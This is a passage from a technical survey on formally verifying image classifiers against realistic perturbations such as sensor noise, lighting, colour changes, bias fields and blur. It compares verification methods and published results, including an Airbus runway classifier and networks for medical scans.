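A proof over a ball also cannot easily replace a probabilistic one. To establish a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 for the Gaussian noise, an engineer could verify a ball that contains 99.99% of the draws. That ball needs a radius of about 0.27, roughly 80 times the worst-case limit. Deep networks have no formula as simple as the one with Φ, so verifiers such as PROVEN compute bounds on the probability instead.

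The formula also shows what correlation does. For correlated noise, σ‖w‖₂ becomes the square root of wᵀCw, where the matrix C contains the variance of each pixel value and the covariance of each pair. Suppose that all 3,072 weights are equal to 1:

| Noise | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Independent, σ = 0.0485 | 0.01% |
| The same, plus an error shared by each row of each colour, with σ = 0.0097 | 0.7% |
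| σ = 0.0485, but identical within each 2 × 2 block of each colour | 3.1% |

Row noise a fifth as strong as the independent noise makes misclassifications about 70 times more frequent, because 32 equal pixel errors add up, while 32 independent ones largely cancel. If the signs of the classifier's weights instead alternated like the squares of a chessboard, the row errors would cancel exactly, and the block noise in the last line could never cause a misclassification. Testing with independent noise may therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the misclassification rate, depending on which patterns the classifier responds to.

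### Nonlinear classifiers

For a linear classifier whose weights are of similar size, the tolerable σ exceeds the worst-case limit by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of pixels. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved that a similar rule holds for nonlinear classifiers under a condition on their decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes.

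The worst-case measure is the Euclidean distance r from the image to the nearest point of the decision boundary. The measure for Gaussian noise is the size R at which the noise changes the classifier's answer with probability δ. If the noise is independent across the d input values and has standard deviation σ, then R = σ√d. For a linear classifier and δ below 1/3, R/r lies between √d/√(2 ln(1/δ)) and √d/√(1 − √(3δ)). In the example with 3,072 weights and δ = 1/10,000, these bounds are 13 and 56, and the exact ratio is 14.9.

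For nonlinear classifiers, the bounds still hold if the boundary near the image is almost flat, but with added factors of 1 − γ and 1 + γ and slightly worse constants. Almost flat means that, within some radius of the image, the whole boundary lies within a distance γr of the plane that touches it at the point nearest the image.

The theorem is hard to use as a guarantee because the radius must be at least as large as the noise. For VGG-19, an image classifier with about 150,000 input values, √d is 388, so the boundary may have to stay nearly flat over a radius hundreds of times the distance r. Franceschi and colleagues do not prove this for any network. They point to two-dimensional slices of another network's boundary, which look nearly straight, and note that the condition need only hold with high probability.

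Their experiments support the rule at moderate failure probabilities. They fitted one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and reused it for VGG-19 on 200 photographs, with δ = 1.5%. With that constant, the rule predicted the tolerable size of uniform noise well across several shapes, from a few large changes to many small ones. The rule also predicted that quantisation would do little harm, and most of 8,000 photographs kept their label when stored with about 3 bits per value.

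Franceschi and colleagues also ran a harder test with signal-dependent noise, adding Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 photographs as a rough imitation of shot noise. With δ = 15%, R/r mostly stayed between the predicted ½√d and 2√d but exceeded the upper limit in some images with large white areas. They suggest this happens because white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise no longer points in a typical direction relative to the boundary. Neither value of δ is close to the error rate of 1 in 100,000 in *MTBF Model for AVs*, and at rates that low a small bend in the boundary could matter much more.

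### Architectures that average out noise

Two networks with the same accuracy on clean images can differ greatly under noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano et al., 2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with and without independent Gaussian noise. It ranked the models by accuracy in both conditions and looked for design choices that improved a model's rank. The noise had a σ between 0.2 and 0.44, four to nine times that of the Samsung sensor at mid-grey.

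Larger patches and smaller input images went with a better change in rank. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers before processing them further. The table compares four versions of one transformer with the same training recipe:

| Patch width | Image width | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 224 | 79.15% | 62.21% | 375 |
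| 32 | 224 | 74.90% | 58.44% | 506 |
| 16 | 384 | 81.10% | 60.23% | 152 |
| 32 | 384 | 78.75% | 59.65% | 354 |

The paper's headline gain of 506 places overstates the benefit of large patches. At an image width of 224, the model with large patches is still less accurate under noise than the one with small patches, and both lose about 17 percentage points of accuracy. The large-patch model also had more room to climb because it started in 1,075th place. The evidence for smaller images is better. With patches of width 16, the version that takes smaller images is less accurate on clean images but more accurate on noisy ones.

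Kim and colleagues attribute both effects to averaging. The mean of k independent errors has a variance of σ²/k, so doubling the width of an averaging filter cuts the variance to a quarter. Shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels across, with proper smoothing, leaves about a third of the variance. Airbus shrinks its runway images by a factor of seven. By the same reasoning, this would leave 1/49 of the variance if the errors are independent and the resizing averages all the pixels it merges. If denoising has already spread an error over a whole block, averaging within the block does not reduce it.

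By the same argument, average pooling, which takes the mean of a small window, should handle noise better than max pooling, which keeps the largest value. In a window of four equal pixels, max pooling raises the result by about one σ on average, because it tends to select the pixel with the largest positive error. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, from scratch on five smaller image collections, using five random seeds for each. Replacing max pooling with average pooling near the input raised accuracy under noise from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on birds.

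Kim and colleagues achieved their largest gain by changing the preprocessing. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions, divide pixel values by about 0.27, whereas many other transformers divide by 0.5. When they fine-tuned one CLIP model on photographs of pets with each setting, accuracy under noise rose from 54.0% to 75.6% with the larger divisor. They attribute this to an upper bound on how much the output can change when the input changes, which is up to 1.91 times higher with the CLIP values. That explanation is incomplete, because the smaller divisor amplifies the picture as much as the noise, and a higher bound does not show that the output actually changes more. The same change in preprocessing raised the accuracy of a transformer trained on labelled images only from 88.2% to 89.2%.

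## Lighting changes

When a cloud covers the sun, every pixel in a picture darkens at once. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the sensor noise but none of this darkening. However, a few numbers can describe a lighting change, so a verifier can search the possible changes much more thoroughly than if every pixel needed its own number.

### Brightness, contrast and gamma

The simplest models apply one curve to every pixel of an image whose values run from 0 to 1:

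- Brightness: T(x; b)ᵢ = xᵢ + b
- Contrast: T(x; c)ᵢ = μ + c(xᵢ − μ), where μ is a fixed grey level
- Gamma: T(x; γ)ᵢ = xᵢ^γ

The table applies them to a three-pixel image, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and also shows the effect of halving the light on the scene.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Brightness, b = 0.2 | (0.4, 0.7, 1.1) |
| Contrast, c = 1.5 and μ = 0.5 | (0.05, 0.5, 1.1) |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | (0.45, 0.71, 0.95) |
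| Half the light | (0.15, 0.36, 0.66) |

The last row is for a camera that raises each value to the power 1/2.2, so halving the light multiplies every stored value by 0.73. The contrast formula with μ = 0 and c = 0.73 reproduces this exactly. A brightness shift cannot, because the bright pixel falls by 0.24 and the dark one by 0.05. The shift x + b is closer to a model of faint glare, which adds the same amount of light everywhere, although engineers often use it to model dimmer or stronger light.

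Two of the rows contain the value 1.1, which no camera can store. A realistic model clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, which destroys information because all pixels pushed past the limit end up equal. Clipping in the clean picture also causes errors when the light is reduced. A pixel at 1 in that picture may have received any amount of light above the sensor's limit. If it received four times the limit, it will still be at 1 when the light halves, although the formula lowers it to 0.73. No function of the stored image can correct this, because the image does not record how much light the pixel received above the limit.

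Cameras also adjust to the light. In a dim scene, automatic exposure keeps the shutter open longer or amplifies the signal, so the picture stays about as bright as before but gains blur or noise. A requirement that models dim light only by darkening the clean image therefore tests a change that the camera has largely corrected, and omits the blur or noise that the correction adds.

Gamma correction leaves black and white unchanged and shifts the tones between them, much as a camera's tone curve does. It is the hardest of the three models to verify because the pixel value is not linear in γ. As γ goes from 0.8 to 1.25, a pixel of 0.2 falls along a curve from 0.276 to 0.134. The curve is convex, so it lies below the straight line between its endpoints and above any of its tangents, and a verifier can use these lines as upper and lower bounds. At γ = 1, the upper bound is 0.213, while the true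 value is 0.2. Splitting the range of γ into smaller pieces reduces the error.

### Hue and saturation

A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, but people seldom think of colour changes in those terms. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes them by hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and lightness. The paper's tool, Semantify-NN, was an early attempt to verify networks against such changes.

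They measure hue h on a scale from 0 to 6, so that one unit is 60 degrees of the wheel. Let m be the smallest of the pixel's three values and d the difference between the largest and the smallest. A change of hue by θ keeps m and d fixed and sets the red value to m + d·φ(h + θ), where

φ(h) = 1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

This function equals 1 for hues near red, falls to 0 between yellow and green, and rises back to 1 between blue and magenta. Green and blue have similar functions. For example, a dull red pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) has h = 0, m = 0.4 and d = 0.4, and shifting its hue by half a unit gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.4), a light orange. Each function is piecewise linear, so a few ReLUs can compute it exactly. Changes of saturation and lightness have similar exact forms. To change the saturation, for example, the tool moves the three colour values towards or away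 from the pixel's lightness.

Multiplying the red, green and blue values by three separate factors would model a coloured lamp more realistically than any of these methods. Under a warm bulb, a grey wall turns yellowish, but rotating the hue of a grey pixel does nothing, because d = 0. The multiplication would also be easier to verify, because the result is linear in the factors.

### Bias fields

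The models above treat every pixel the same way regardless of its position, whereas a bias field lets the change vary smoothly across the image. Bias fields come from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where imperfect equipment makes the same tissue look brighter in one part of a scan than in another. *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (2020) used them to attack networks that read chest X-rays.

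Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, use polynomials in pixel position. For an image n pixels high and m pixels wide, a third-order field is

B(i, j) = Σ aₜ₉ (i/n)ᵗ (j/m)ᵍ, where t and g each run from 0 to 3 and aₜ₉ is the coefficient for that pair,

so it has 4 × 4 = 16 coefficients. The perturbation function multiplies each pixel by one field and adds another, which makes 32 parameters in all. With fields of order zero it reduces to a uniform scaling and a uniform shift.

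The experiments use only the multiplying field. The constant coefficient may lie anywhere from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and each of the other 15 from −ε/15 to ε/15. In the corner where i and j are close to zero, only the constant matters, so the multiplier stays within ε of 1. In the opposite corner all 16 coefficients count in full, and the multiplier can differ from 1 by up to 2ε. Turning the picture upside down therefore changes the requirement. Only the 15 non-constant coefficients can make the lighting uneven, so the multiplier never differs by more than ε between two places in the same picture.

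*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes a benchmark of this kind with ε = 0.06. One corner can therefore be at most 6 percentage points brighter than another, on top of a uniform scaling of up to 6%. Real scans can be far more uneven. To imitate them, *Unsupervised Decomposition Networks for Bias Field Correction in MR Image* (2023) uses low-level fields that range from 0.8 to 1.2 and high-level fields that range from 0.3 to 1.7. *Structure and Smoothness Constrained Dual Networks for MR Bias Field Correction* (2025) also simulates strengths from 0.3 to 1.7. Even the low-level fields vary by 0.4 across the image, nearly seven times as much as the benchmark allows.

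A polynomial field is linear in its coefficients, which is convenient for verification. Above ε = 0.5, however, the multiplier can become negative, which makes no sense for a lighting change. *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) avoids this by drawing a smooth surface through a grid of control points and taking its exponential, which is always positive, but the perturbation function is then no longer linear in its parameters.

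Neither kind of field can represent cast shadows. Suppose a shadow cuts the brightness from 100% to 40% at a sharp edge. A smooth field has to pass through the values between, so close to the edge it will be wrong by about 30 percentage points on at least one side. A smooth field also cannot reproduce the small, saturated spots that a low sun makes in a lens, or the way a moving lamp brightens one side of an object and darkens the other. The lamp's effect depends on the object's shape, which a formula based on pixel position does not include. Researchers have tried to learn such changes from photographs instead.

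### The prepended layer, step by step

In a query about one image, the clean pixels are constants, so brightness, contrast and polynomial bias fields are linear in θ, apart from clipping. An ordinary network layer can compute these linear functions. For example, a classifier might output "edge" when the margin x₃ − x₁ − 0.3 is positive. For the earlier three-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the clean margin is 0.4.

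1. The parameters become the input of the network. For brightness, this is the single number b.
2. A new layer computes each pixel as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For brightness, the weights are 1, 1, 1 and the constants 0.2, 0.5, 0.9. For contrast with μ = 0.5, the weights are −0.3, 0, 0.4 and every constant is 0.5. A first-order bias field a₀ + a₁p, with the pixels at positions p = 0, ½ and 1, needs two inputs. The weights for a₀ are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, those for a₁ are 0, 0.25, 0.9, and the constants are zero.
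3. Two ReLUs per pixel clip the result v to the range from 0 to 1, by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(v)).
4. The classifier receives the clipped pixels. Its own weights stay as they were.
5. The verifier receives a range for the inputs, such as −0.3 ≤ b ≤ 0.3, and searches for a value at which the margin is zero or negative.

Without the clipping in step 3, b cancels in x₃ − x₁ and the margin is 0.4 for every shift. With clipping, x₃ stays at 1 once b passes 0.1, and from there the margin is 0.5 − b. The margin is at least 0.2 throughout the range, but it reaches zero at b = 0.5, outside the range. A verifier that left out the clipping would prove the classifier safe at b = 0.55, even though a camera would store (0.75, 1, 1) and the classifier would miss the edge.

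One extended network can handle brightness changes for all images. The formula only adds b to the pixels, so the pixels can be extra inputs that the engineer fixes at each image's values. For contrast and multiplicative bias fields, the pixel values become part of the new layer's weights, so each image needs its own copy of that layer. The 2022 benchmark therefore supplies a separate network for every image. Each network has about 45,000 nodes but only 16 inputs, whereas most image benchmarks that year had about 3,000 inputs or more.

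With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) added input splitting and GPU computation to an existing verifier, VeriNet. The extended tool could analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, about 800 times as many ReLUs as in the Airbus runway classifier. The networks were trained on small photographs, full-sized photographs and MRI scans.

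### Proofs for changes of colour

Mohapatra and colleagues used the same construction for colour, with ReLUs such as those in φ as the extra layer. They compared it with two methods that have no extra layer. The cruder one encloses all the recoloured images in a single pixel ball, and the other gives every pixel value its own range. For each method, they looked for the largest colour change that a standard verifier could prove harmless. They used a grid search over the parameter to set an upper limit, the smallest change at which they found a misclassification. The table shows averages for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with hue on a scale from 0 to 6 and the other two on scales from 0 to 1.

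| | Hue | Saturation | Lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with one pixel ball | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Proved with a range for each pixel value | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Proved with the prepended layer | 0.395 | 0.169 | 0.080 |
| Proved with the prepended layer and splitting | 1.794 | 0.389 | 0.273 |
| Smallest failure found by grid search | 1.964 | 0.404 | 0.303 |

With splitting, the proofs reach about 90% or more of the way to the first known failure, so there is little left to gain. On another CIFAR-10 network, which was fully connected, the proofs for hue stopped at 0.97, while the search first found failures at 1.46. Across the paper's four networks, the prepended layer alone extends the provable range by a factor of between 40 and 110 over the pixel ball, a large gain but smaller than the two to three orders of magnitude claimed in the paper's introduction. The figures are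 also somewhat optimistic, because each image was tested against only one randomly chosen wrong class, and the network might have switched to another class earlier.

The splitting matters because, by a theorem in the same paper, a verifier that proves a set of images safe in one pass, with one set of linear bounds, also proves every weighted average of those images safe. For a brightness shift without clipping, this adds no new images, because the average of two shifted images is another shifted image. But a hue shift halfway round the colour wheel turns the dull red pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) into the cyan (0.4, 0.8, 0.8), and the average of the two is grey. A single pass over the whole wheel could therefore succeed only if the network also recognised the object in grey. The verifier instead proves short arcs of the wheel one at a time, because the averages within a short arc stay close to it.

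The running time grows with the number of pieces. A few were enough for colour, but rotating an image would have required about 40,000. For such cases, Mohapatra and colleagues compute each neuron's range separately for every piece, merge the ranges, and build a single set of linear bounds for all the pieces.

### Why interval bounds gain nothing

In the two-pixel network described earlier, giving each pixel its own interval made a brightness shift as hard to verify as the pixel ball. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that, for any network and any image, interval bound propagation computes the same bounds for all brightness shifts up to λ as for the whole pixel ball of radius λ.

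The new layer computes xᵢ + b, so when b runs from −λ to λ, its interval for pixel i is [xᵢ − λ, xᵢ + λ], the same interval that describes the pixel ball. Both calculations then apply the same operations to the same intervals, so they must give the same result. Henriksen and Lomuscio expect similar looseness for higher-order bias fields, where each pixel again gets its own interval and the connection between pixels is lost.

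Symbolic interval propagation keeps the connection with linear bounds, as in the two-pixel example. The three-pixel image shows the effect for shifts b up to 0.3, with clipping. Interval arithmetic places x₁ between 0 and 0.5 and x₃ between 0.6 and 1, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the proof fails. Linear bounds give x₃ ≥ 0.8 + ⅔b and x₁ ≤ 0.25 + ⅚b. Most of b cancels in the difference, which leaves a margin of at least 0.25 − b/6. This is at least 0.2 over the whole range, which in this case is the exact minimum.

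Every symbolic bound has one coefficient for each input. Henriksen and Lomuscio estimate that computing the bounds for a network with n inputs takes about as much computation as running the network 2(n + 1) times. That is 34 runs for a bias field with 16 coefficients, but more than 6,000 for a pixel ball around a small colour photograph.

### Training against bias fields

Training a network on loose bounds reduces its accuracy because it must satisfy limits that no real image would reach. Henriksen and Lomuscio tested this by training networks with two methods. Both methods add a penalty to the usual training loss, based on an upper bound on how far any wrong class's score can exceed the correct class's score over all fields in the range. Both compute the penalty by tracing linear bounds back from the output, but one uses intervals for the intermediate neurons and the other uses symbolic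 bounds. The results below are for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, with the penalty and the ordinary loss weighted equally. An image is certified if the network provably classifies it correctly under every field in the range.

| ε | Accuracy, intervals | Accuracy, symbolic | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, intervals | Certified, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 65.7% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
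| 5 | 72.1% | 81.0% | 41.2% | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 79.6% | 5.7% | 64.9% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 54.8% | 78.7% | 0.0% | 49.6% | 70.2% |
| 40 | 46.3% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 62.9% |

Ordinary training gives an accuracy of 82.9%. At the largest range, training with symbolic bounds lowers accuracy by about 6 points and training with intervals lowers it by almost 37. Symbolic training has an even larger advantage on MRI scans of brain tumours, where it certified 96.6% of the test images at ε = 40 and interval training certified 44.3%. Interval training did slightly better on these scans only at ε = 1, with 98.1% against 97.5%. Symbolic training is slower. For the seven-layer network, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took about 30 seconds with ordinary training, roughly two minutes with intervals and more than four with symbolic bounds. For a network with 17 million parameters,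 symbolic training took nearly 12 minutes an epoch.

Henriksen and Lomuscio tested all the networks with the symbolic method in a single pass, without splitting. A zero in the column for ordinary training therefore means only that these bounds proved nothing, and the network may still be right under many of the fields. Networks trained with the same bounds have an advantage in this test, because their training favoured tight bounds.

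They also give no unit for ε. The value ε = 40 cannot go directly into their formula, because the constant coefficient could then range from −39 to 41. If the unit is one hundredth, the multiplier can vary by up to 0.4 across an image, as much as in the weaker MRI simulations. If the unit is one step of an 8-bit image, 1/255, the limit is only 0.16. Whether the 96.6% covers even mild unevenness in a real scanner depends on the unit.

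### The Airbus runway classifier

Elboher and colleagues combined brightness changes and noise in single queries. Their images show objects seen from an aircraft on the ground and come from a project in which Airbus recorded video on 400 flights over two years. For each image, the verifier Marabou checked whether the classification would stay the same under any brightness shift of up to β combined with any pixel-ball perturbation of up to ε. In the prepended layer, b ranges from −β to β, and each clean pixel may vary by up to ε rather than staying fixed.

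They tested six values of β, from 0 to 0.5, and five of ε, from 0 to 0.2, which gives 30 combinations for each image. Running all of them would have been slow, since a single query could take about six hours before they stopped it. But the results are monotone. A counterexample for small ranges is also a counterexample for any larger ranges that contain them, and a proof for large ranges also holds for any smaller ranges within them.

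The search starts with the largest noise and no brightness shift. If the verifier finds a counterexample, every larger shift at that noise level must also fail, so the search moves to the next lower noise level. If the verifier finds a proof, every lower noise level with that shift must also pass, so the search moves to the next larger shift. Each answer settles a row or a column of the grid, so the search needs at most 10 queries, compared with 30 for an exhaustive search. A query that times out settles no other points on the grid, and the search has to fill in some of the gaps. The verifier ran 13,231 queries, about 12 per image, and the algorithm deduced the other 59% of the answers.

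The table gives the number of images, out of 1,097, for which Marabou proved the answer safe.

| Noise ε | No shift | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 1,044 | 1,013 | 988 | 958 |
| 0.05 | 235 | 194 | 146 | 100 | 69 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Elboher and colleagues' conclusion that brightness has only a minor effect is fair for the top row, where the largest shift removes 13% of the proofs, but not for a noise level of 0.05, where the same shift removes 78%. Part of this loss may come from queries that timed out, but the number of images with a counterexample also rose, from 325 with no shift to 533 with a shift of 0.4. Testing brightness and noise separately would not have shown how much larger their combined effect is.

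The joint queries also exclude some of the unneeded perturbations in the pixel ball. A shift of up to 0.1 plus noise of up to 0.05 can change a pixel by up to 0.15. Marabou proved 194 images safe against that combination, but only four against the full ball of radius 0.15.

The proofs for large shifts have a weakness because the encoding does not clip pixel values. The average pixel value in these images is about 0.26, so a shift of −0.5 takes an average pixel to about −0.24, which no camera can record. The real picture would be black wherever the original was below 0.5, and the proof does not cover that picture. The three-pixel classifier above passes without clipping but fails with it, and the same could be true of some of the 958 images in the last column.

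#### Contrast

For contrast, the encoding needs a separate network for each image, and a binary search over nine sizes replaced the grid. The search took 3,915 queries, 62% fewer than the grid would have needed. At size γ, c ranges from 1 − γ to 1 + γ. Of the 1,145 images that the classifier labels correctly, 1,103 passed at γ = 0.1, 839 at 0.5 and 241 at 0.9. Elboher and colleagues consider the classifier about equally robust to contrast and brightness, but at 0.5 the pass rate is 73% for contrast and 87% for brightness, even though this contrast change alters no pixel by more than 0.37. It is also unreasonable to require robustness at very large values of γ. At γ = 1 the range includes c = 0, which turns every image into the same grey square, so only images of a single class could pass.

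The paper does not combine contrast with noise. The contrast formula multiplies the variable c by the pixel value. Noise makes the pixel value a variable too, so the product is no longer linear, and most verifiers accept only linear operations and simple functions such as ReLU.

The difficulty depends on whether the noise η is added before or after the contrast changes. If it is added after, the pixel is μ + c(xᵢ − μ) + ηᵢ, which is linear in both c and η, so a prepended layer can compute it. This order suits haze, which lowers the contrast of a scene before the sensor adds its noise. Noise added before the contrast changes can also be handled, if a slightly stronger requirement is acceptable. Scaling by at most 1 + γ turns noise of up to ε into noise of up to (1 + γ)ε, so a proof that allows later noise of up to (1 + γ)ε covers both orders.

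### Whether noise is worse than brightness

The Airbus classifier failed far more often under "noise" than under brightness shifts. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam instead found that brightness shifts exposed more severe failures than the pixel ball. They verified small networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays or classify skin lesions. For a convolutional network on X-rays, runs with brightness shifts produced 23 counterexamples, while runs with the ball produced only one.

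Their shifts were 5/255 and 10/255, but their balls had radii between 1/255 and 5/255. As they point out, every shift of 5/255 lies inside the ball of radius 5/255. When the sizes are equal, as in the Airbus comparison at 0.1, the ball therefore always produces at least as many failures as the shift on the same images. The choice of sizes largely determines which perturbation appears to be worse.

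DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam also conclude that realistic perturbations are harder to verify. With two minutes per query, Marabou left 71 of 320 queries undecided, most of them for brightness. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of these, and 62 had counterexamples. The larger ranges could also explain the difficulty, since a shift of 10/255 brings more images close to a change of class. On the Airbus classifier, with both perturbation sizes at 0.1, proofs for brightness were much faster. The brightness model is reasonable for X-rays, because many digital systems store the logarithm of the detector signal, so a longer exposure adds a constant to every pixel. Skin photographs come from ordinary cameras, so multiplying the pixel values would be more accurate for them.

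A fair comparison would start from the perturbation sizes that occur in use. The Samsung phone sensor described earlier has noise with a standard deviation of 0.047 at mid-grey. If the Airbus camera were equally noisy, shrinking the image by a factor of seven would reduce this to about 0.007, provided the errors are independent. The smallest ball that Elboher and colleagues tested has a radius of 0.05, which is more than seven standard deviations. Such noise would push any of the 1,024 pixels outside that ball in only about one in ten billion images. The 235 proofs at this radius are therefore excellent evidence against failures from sensor noise, while the 325 counterexamples are hardly evidence of such failures, because they depend on a pattern of changes that random noise would almost never produce.

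Tests on a network from Boeing show that the verification result depends heavily on how many pixels can change independently. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, by Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, studies a network with about 2 million parameters that finds 16 points on a runway, from which other software calculates the position of a landing aircraft. To pass, the network had to keep every point on exactly the same pixel. It passed on 16 of 20 images for brightness shifts of up to 0.05. For a ball of radius 0.001, in which pixels can change independently, it passed on none: 8 queries produced counterexamples and 12 ran out of time. When the radius was fixed at 0.01 and only pixels close to the runway points could vary, the network passed on every image with neighbourhoods of size 2 and on none with neighbourhoods of size 64.

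## Blur, haze and camera movement

With noise and lighting changes, a pixel's new value depends only on its old value. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so a thin white line can fade to dark grey even though the image's total light stays the same.

The usual description of blur is a convolution. A kernel K is a small square grid of weights, and convolution replaces each pixel of an image I with a weighted sum of the pixels around it:

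(I ∗ K)[i, j] = Σ I[i + k, j + l] · K[k, l], where k and l are the offsets from the kernel's centre.

If a kernel's weights sum to 1, the overall brightness does not change. The identity kernel has a 1 at its centre and zeros elsewhere, so it leaves the image unchanged. A 3×3 box blur has nine weights of 1/9. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) describes the motion blur kernel as the path of the camera or the object during the exposure, projected onto the image. Uniform movement gives a straight line of equal weights, a shaking hand gives an irregular curve, and poor focus gives a disk. Using one kernel for the whole image is a simplification, because the kernel varies from place to place when the camera rotates or the scene has depth.

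### Every kernel of a given size

An engineer who does not know the kernel might want a proof that covers every possible kernel. In *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022) give each pixel an interval from the lowest to the highest value in its neighbourhood, which for kernels of size 3 is the 3 × 3 square around the pixel. A weighted average of these values cannot fall outside the interval, and a kernel whose only non-zero weight is a 1 can reach either end. The bounds assume that no weight is negative and that the weights sum to 1, so they do not cover sharpening, whose kernel subtracts the neighbours from the centre.

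Each pixel's interval is as narrow as it can be, but together the intervals allow many images that no kernel could produce. For a white vertical line, one pixel wide, on a black background, the pixels in the line and in the columns on either side all get the interval from 0 to 1. Away from the ends of the line, a kernel whose weights sum to 1 turns every row into the same three values, which also sum to 1, so only two of them can vary independently. If the line is 28 pixels high, the intervals let 84 values vary independently. They allow a completely black image, which no such kernel could produce from the line.

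The black picture makes the requirement impossible to meet for many images. With size 3, the set for any digit drawn on black with strokes up to two pixels wide includes the black picture. A classifier gives that picture only one answer, so it can meet the requirement on such digits from at most one class. With size 5, the limit is four pixels, which probably includes most ordinary handwriting at this resolution.

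Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tested small networks on 50 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 100 from CIFAR-10. At size 3, the best result was a proof for 30% of the correctly classified digits, and the worst was 0%. They suggest that the networks rely more on texture than on object structure, but loose bounds are a simpler explanation, especially as their verifier, DeepPoly, is incomplete.

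In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) reimplemented the method as a baseline and could not verify any query with it on any of their networks. At kernel size 3, the verifier found counterexamples for 196 of 197 queries and timed out on the other. Those counterexamples are images inside the intervals, but there may be no kernel that produces them.

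### One kernel with a strength

At the other extreme, an engineer can fix the type of blur and vary only its size. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) notes that kernel sizes are whole numbers, so an image has only finitely many box-blurred versions. A tool can run the network on each of them without needing bounds.

Brückner and Lomuscio vary the blur continuously. They start from the identity kernel and move in a straight line to a chosen kernel as the strength z goes from 0 to 1. Their 3 × 3 example is camera shake at 45°, whose full-strength kernel has three weights of 1/3 running from the top right to the bottom left. The centre must fall from 1 to 1/3, so its weight is 1 − 2z/3. The two corners on the diagonal must rise from 0 to 1/3, so theirs is z/3. The other six cells stay at zero:

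```
 0        0         z/3
 0     1 − 2z/3      0
z/3       0          0
```

Applied to the vertical white line, this kernel gives every row the following values:

| Strength z | Left of the line | On the line | Right of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A white line running from bottom left to top right would change only at its ends, because elsewhere the kernel averages white pixels with other white pixels.

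The kernel has the form K = A·z + B, where A and B are constant grids. Convolution is linear, so for an image I, I ∗ K = (I ∗ A)·z + I ∗ B. An engineer computes I ∗ A and I ∗ B once, then uses the first as the weights and the second as the constants of a prepended layer, as for brightness. The verifier then has a single input, z, and can split its range.

Brückner and Lomuscio prove the same result for any number of parameters, although all their experiments use one. If a verifier took the nine weights of a 3 × 3 kernel as inputs, constrained to sum to 1, it could handle the every-kernel requirement exactly. The constraint leaves eight free numbers for the whole image, whereas the intervals allow one for every pixel value.

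The experiments used kernels of size 3, 5, 7 and 9 at strengths from 0.2 to 1. The networks included three small fully connected ones for MNIST, with 45 queries per setting, and a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters for CIFAR-10, tested on 50 images. The verifier settled every query on these networks. The table shows the share it proved safe when z could take any value from 0 to 1.

| Kernel | Digits, size 3 | Digits, size 9 | ResNet18, size 3 | ResNet18, size 9 |
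|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 98% | 20% | 64% | 20% |
| Movement at 0° | 98% | 58% | 84% | 38% |
| Movement at 45° | 98% | 36% | 80% | 34% |
| Movement at 90° | 98% | 80% | 84% | 34% |
| Movement at 135° | 93% | 29% | 70% | 42% |
| Sharpening | 100% | 96% | 92% | 80% |

At a strength of 0.2, the verifier proved at least 42 of the 45 digit queries and 44 of the 50 ResNet18 queries with every kernel. Strength and kernel size affected the results much more than network size did.

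The direction of movement matters a good deal for the digits, but part of the difference comes from how the kernels are built. Neighbouring pixels on a diagonal are √2 times as far apart as neighbours in a row, so a diagonal kernel of size 9 describes a movement about 40% longer than a horizontal one. The fair comparisons are therefore 0° with 90° and 45° with 135°. Vertical movement affects the digits less than horizontal movement does, and movement at 45° affects them less than movement at 135°. This is probably because many pen strokes are upright or lean to the right, and blur along a stroke leaves most of it intact.

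### Shorter movements

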